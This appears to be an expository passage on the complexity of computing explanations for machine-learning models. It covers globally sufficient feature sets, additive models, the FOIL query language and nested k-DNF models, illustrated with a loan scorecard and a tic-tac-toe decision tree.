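On the lender's scorecard, owning a home earns a point but never affects a decision. Without that point, an applicant can have 0, 4 or 8 points, and with it 1, 5 or 9, so the point never takes anyone from below 6 to 6 or more. Someone who reads the scorecard line by line would probably think owning a home helps.

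Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, study questions about a whole model as well as about single predictions. They call a set S of features globally sufficient if knowing those features always settles the prediction, whatever their values are:

```
∀x, z ∈ F:  [xi = zi for every i in S]  →  κ(x) = κ(z)
```

For the scorecard, income and credit history form such a set. A single prediction can have many AXps, but Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has only one irreducible globally sufficient set. It contains exactly the features that matter for at least one input. The deletion algorithm therefore finds the same set regardless of the order in which it frees the features.

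This reverses the order of difficulty for trees and linear models:

| Smallest sufficient set | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| For one prediction | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| For the whole model | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

In a tree, a feature matters for some input if two leaves with different classes have paths that conflict on that feature and no other, which a program can check by comparing every pair of leaves. In a linear model, a feature matters for some input if some combination of the other weights falls just short of the threshold. These combinations are easy to list for three features, but their number doubles with each added feature.

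A global explanation may be easy to compute but unhelpful. Each of the five features in the tic-tac-toe tree matters for some board, so the tree's globally sufficient set contains all five, and a player can't learn from it how the tree uses them.

Bassan and colleagues also say that for decision trees, it is harder to tell whether a feature is irrelevant to one prediction than to the whole model. This doesn't hold for ordinary trees unless P = NP, because a program can quickly find all the CXps of a tree's prediction, and a feature that is in none of them is irrelevant to that prediction. Their proof concerns a broader class of diagrams, in which branches can join up again.

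### Why the range of inputs matters for additive models

A generalized additive model replaces the fixed points on a scorecard with a function for each feature:

```
total = β0 + β1·f1(x1) + β2·f2(x2) + … + βn·fn(xn)
```

An additive classifier applies a separate function to each feature, adds the results, and predicts 1 if the total is at least 0. Such models are considered interpretable because a reader can look at each feature's function separately. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that how much computation it takes to explain them depends on which values the features may take.

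To find a smallest sufficient set, a program ranks the features as it did for the scorecard, but it first needs the highest and lowest value of each function. If a feature has only a few possible values, the program can try them all, so the task is in P for any kind of function. If a feature can take any number in a range, the difficulty depends on the kind of function. The program can directly calculate the extremes of a spline, a smooth curve made of simple pieces. If the function is a neural network, the extremes may be hard to find, and the task becomes coNP-hard.

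The same hardness result covers whole-number features with a huge range. But an income recorded in whole dollars up to a million has only a million possible values, which a computer can try quickly.

Allowing more values can also make a question easier to answer. Suppose the lender awards fractions of a point for income and credit history. An applicant could have 4 points for income and 1.6 for credit history, and owning a home would raise her total from 5.6 to 6.6 and win her the loan. With continuous features, the other contributions can add up to any total between their lowest and highest, so there are no gaps like the one between 4 and 8. A program only needs to check whether that range comes close enough to the threshold for the feature to make a difference. For models built from splines, this takes polynomial time, whereas the version with discrete values is coNP-complete.

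For decision trees and ordinary neural networks, Bassan and colleagues found no such dependence on the range of inputs. In the case of trees, this is because a tree can distinguish only as many ranges of a feature as its thresholds create.

They suggest making hard questions manageable by grouping a feature's values into bands or rounding the model's weights. Both methods are common in practice, but they can change the model, so the explanation is exact only if the lender also uses the changed version to make decisions.

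### Letting users write their own questions

The grades depend on which questions researchers choose, as Barceló and colleagues admit. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) presents an alternative, a language called FOIL (first-order interpretability logic) in which users can write their own questions.

FOIL describes models with yes-or-no features and two classes. Its variables stand for inputs in which some values may be blank, written ⊥. Its two basic statements are Pos(x), which means that x has no blanks and gets class 1, and x ⊆ y, which means that filling in zero or more blanks in x gives y. For example, (⊥,⊥,1,⊥,1) ⊆ (0,0,1,0,1). From these, one can define Full(x), which means that x has no blanks.

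The WHY question for an input x then looks like this:

```
SR(x, y)  =  Full(x)  ∧  y ⊆ x
             ∧  ∀z [ (y ⊆ z ∧ Full(z))  →  (Pos(x) ↔ Pos(z)) ]
```

In words, y contains some of the values of x, and every way of filling in its blanks gives the same class as x. This is the definition of a sufficient set. For the tic-tac-toe tree, it is true if x is (0,0,1,0,1) and y is (⊥,⊥,1,⊥,1). Another line makes the answer irreducible:

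```
AXp(x, y)  =  SR(x, y)  ∧  ∀z [ (z ⊆ y ∧ SR(x, z))  →  z = y ]
```

Users can ask many other questions, such as whether the model ever treats two applicants differently when they differ only in gender. The prototype also has a friendlier notation that resembles a database query. In tests on 24 trees with up to 1,000 leaves and 350 features, every query came from a restricted part of the language and took at most 2.5 seconds.

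Some natural questions in FOIL are hard to answer even when the model is a decision tree. Arenas and colleagues call an input stable if changing any single feature leaves its class the same. In the tic-tac-toe tree, the board with all four corners is a stable win, because x can lose any one corner and still have two on the same side. Suppose we know only that x lacks the centre and the top-left corner. Then no way of filling in the other squares gives a stable win, because x needs the bottom-right corner to win. Deciding in general whether a partly known input has a stable, positive completion is NP-hard for trees.

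Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues (2023), in *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees*, found two deeper problems with FOIL. One is that it can't express whether an AXp is a smallest one, because it can't compare the sizes of sets. Suppose a model predicts 1 if all the features in one group are 1 or all those in another group are 1. If every feature is 1, each group is an AXp. Once the groups are large enough, any given FOIL formula can't distinguish two groups of equal size from two that differ in size by one feature.

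The other problem is computational complexity. NP and Σ₂ᴾ are the first two levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which continues without limit, and each level has some FOIL question about decision trees that is hard for it.

The 2023 paper adds a way to compare sizes and restricts how users can combine "for all" and "there exists". A program can then answer any fixed yes-or-no question with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver. Finding a best explanation, such as a smallest AXp, takes a polynomial number of calls. The software took seconds on trees with thousands of nodes. For a 500-leaf tree that classified handwritten digits, it found that adding one white pixel to a picture of a 3 changed the prediction, while inverting every pixel in a picture of an 8 did not.

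*ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) extends these guarantees to any type of model for which a program can quickly check whether all completions of a partial input get the same class. This covers trees and some kinds of logical circuit. Rule lists in general don't qualify, because checking whether a list made from a formula always predicts 0 means deciding whether the formula has no solution.

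The 2023 paper argues that judging a model by all the questions a language can express gives a more general measure of interpretability than judging it by a few chosen questions. But researchers still have to choose the language. Decision trees look very hard to explain if users can ask any question in FOIL, but manageable if users are limited to its restricted successors.

A query language suits the view that explanations depend on who asks, since users can define what they want to know. But FOIL can refer only to inputs and their classes, so the engineer can't use it to ask which squares the tic-tac-toe tree tested. A refused applicant is also unlikely to write a logical formula, so someone at the bank would have to choose the question for her.

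### Cheap explanations and short ones

An explanation that answers the right question and is quick to compute may still be of little use to a person. For some of the rule lists that Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested, the average AXp had almost 16 conditions. A computer can also explain a prediction from a tree with a million leaves, though nobody could read the tree. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they say that most definitions refer to people's subjective judgments.

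Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, call a model explainable if a program can find its explanations efficiently, and interpretable if the explanations are short. A model meets their standard of interpretability for a number k if every input has an AXp with at most k features. Unlike a complexity class, k can describe a single model. The function that the tic-tac-toe tree computes meets the standard for k = 3, even though the tree has paths with five tests, because one or two squares explain any predicted win and three explain any prediction of 0.

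Short AXps also guarantee short answers to the WHYNOT question. If an input with a different class has an AXp with at most k features, copying that AXp's values into the original input changes its class by altering at most k features.

When explanations are short, not many are needed either. Cooper and colleagues prove that, for a model with yes-or-no features, if k features are always enough to explain a decision, then at most k^k different reasons are needed to cover all the inputs in a class. For k = 3, that is 27 reasons per class. The tic-tac-toe function needs only five for class 1 and two for class 0.

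Among common models, only decision trees with a small limit on depth are guaranteed to meet the standard. Linear models, random forests, neural networks and rule lists may all need explanations that grow with the number of features. But some functions with short explanations need deep trees. For example, if a model predicts 1 only when at least three of five features are 1, three features are always enough to explain its prediction, but any decision tree that computes the same function must sometimes test all five.

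Cooper and colleagues therefore designed a new kind of model. A DNF, or formula in disjunctive normal form, joins terms with "or", and each term joins literals with "and". To build what they call a nested k-DNF, one arranges literals in a table with k rows and k columns. Here is a table for k = 2:

```
x1 = 1    x2 = 1
x3 = 1    x4 = 1
```

Each term takes up to k literals in total, starting from the left end of one or more rows. A term can therefore be "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" or "x1 = 1 and x3 = 1", but not "x2 = 1 and x4 = 1", which skips the first column.

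This restriction keeps explanations short for both classes. Explaining a prediction of 1 takes only one true term, which has at most k literals. Explaining a prediction of 0 takes a false literal in every term. A false literal makes every term that reaches it in its row false, so one false literal from each row is enough. For the model "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4)", a reason for predicting 0 could be that x1 = 0 and x3 = 0.

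In tests on 11 datasets, these DNF models were about as accurate overall as CART trees of depth k. With k = 6, both reached about 67% on the COMPAS data, where the tree had 51 leaves on average and the DNF had six terms. On the tic-tac-toe data, the tree reached 92% but the DNF reached at most 79%. Comparing the number of leaves with the number of terms also favours the DNFs, because a tree's leaves cover both classes while the terms describe only one, so a reader has to work out the reason for a prediction of 0 from the terms.

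The length of an explanation is a better guide than computing time to whether a person can use it, but length can also mislead. Suppose a model has 100 yes-or-no features and predicts 1 if an even number of them are 1. Changing any feature changes the prediction, so the only AXp for any input contains all 100. A program can return this AXp without any search, but no AXp for a model with 100 features could be longer. Yet a person can understand the whole model from one sentence.
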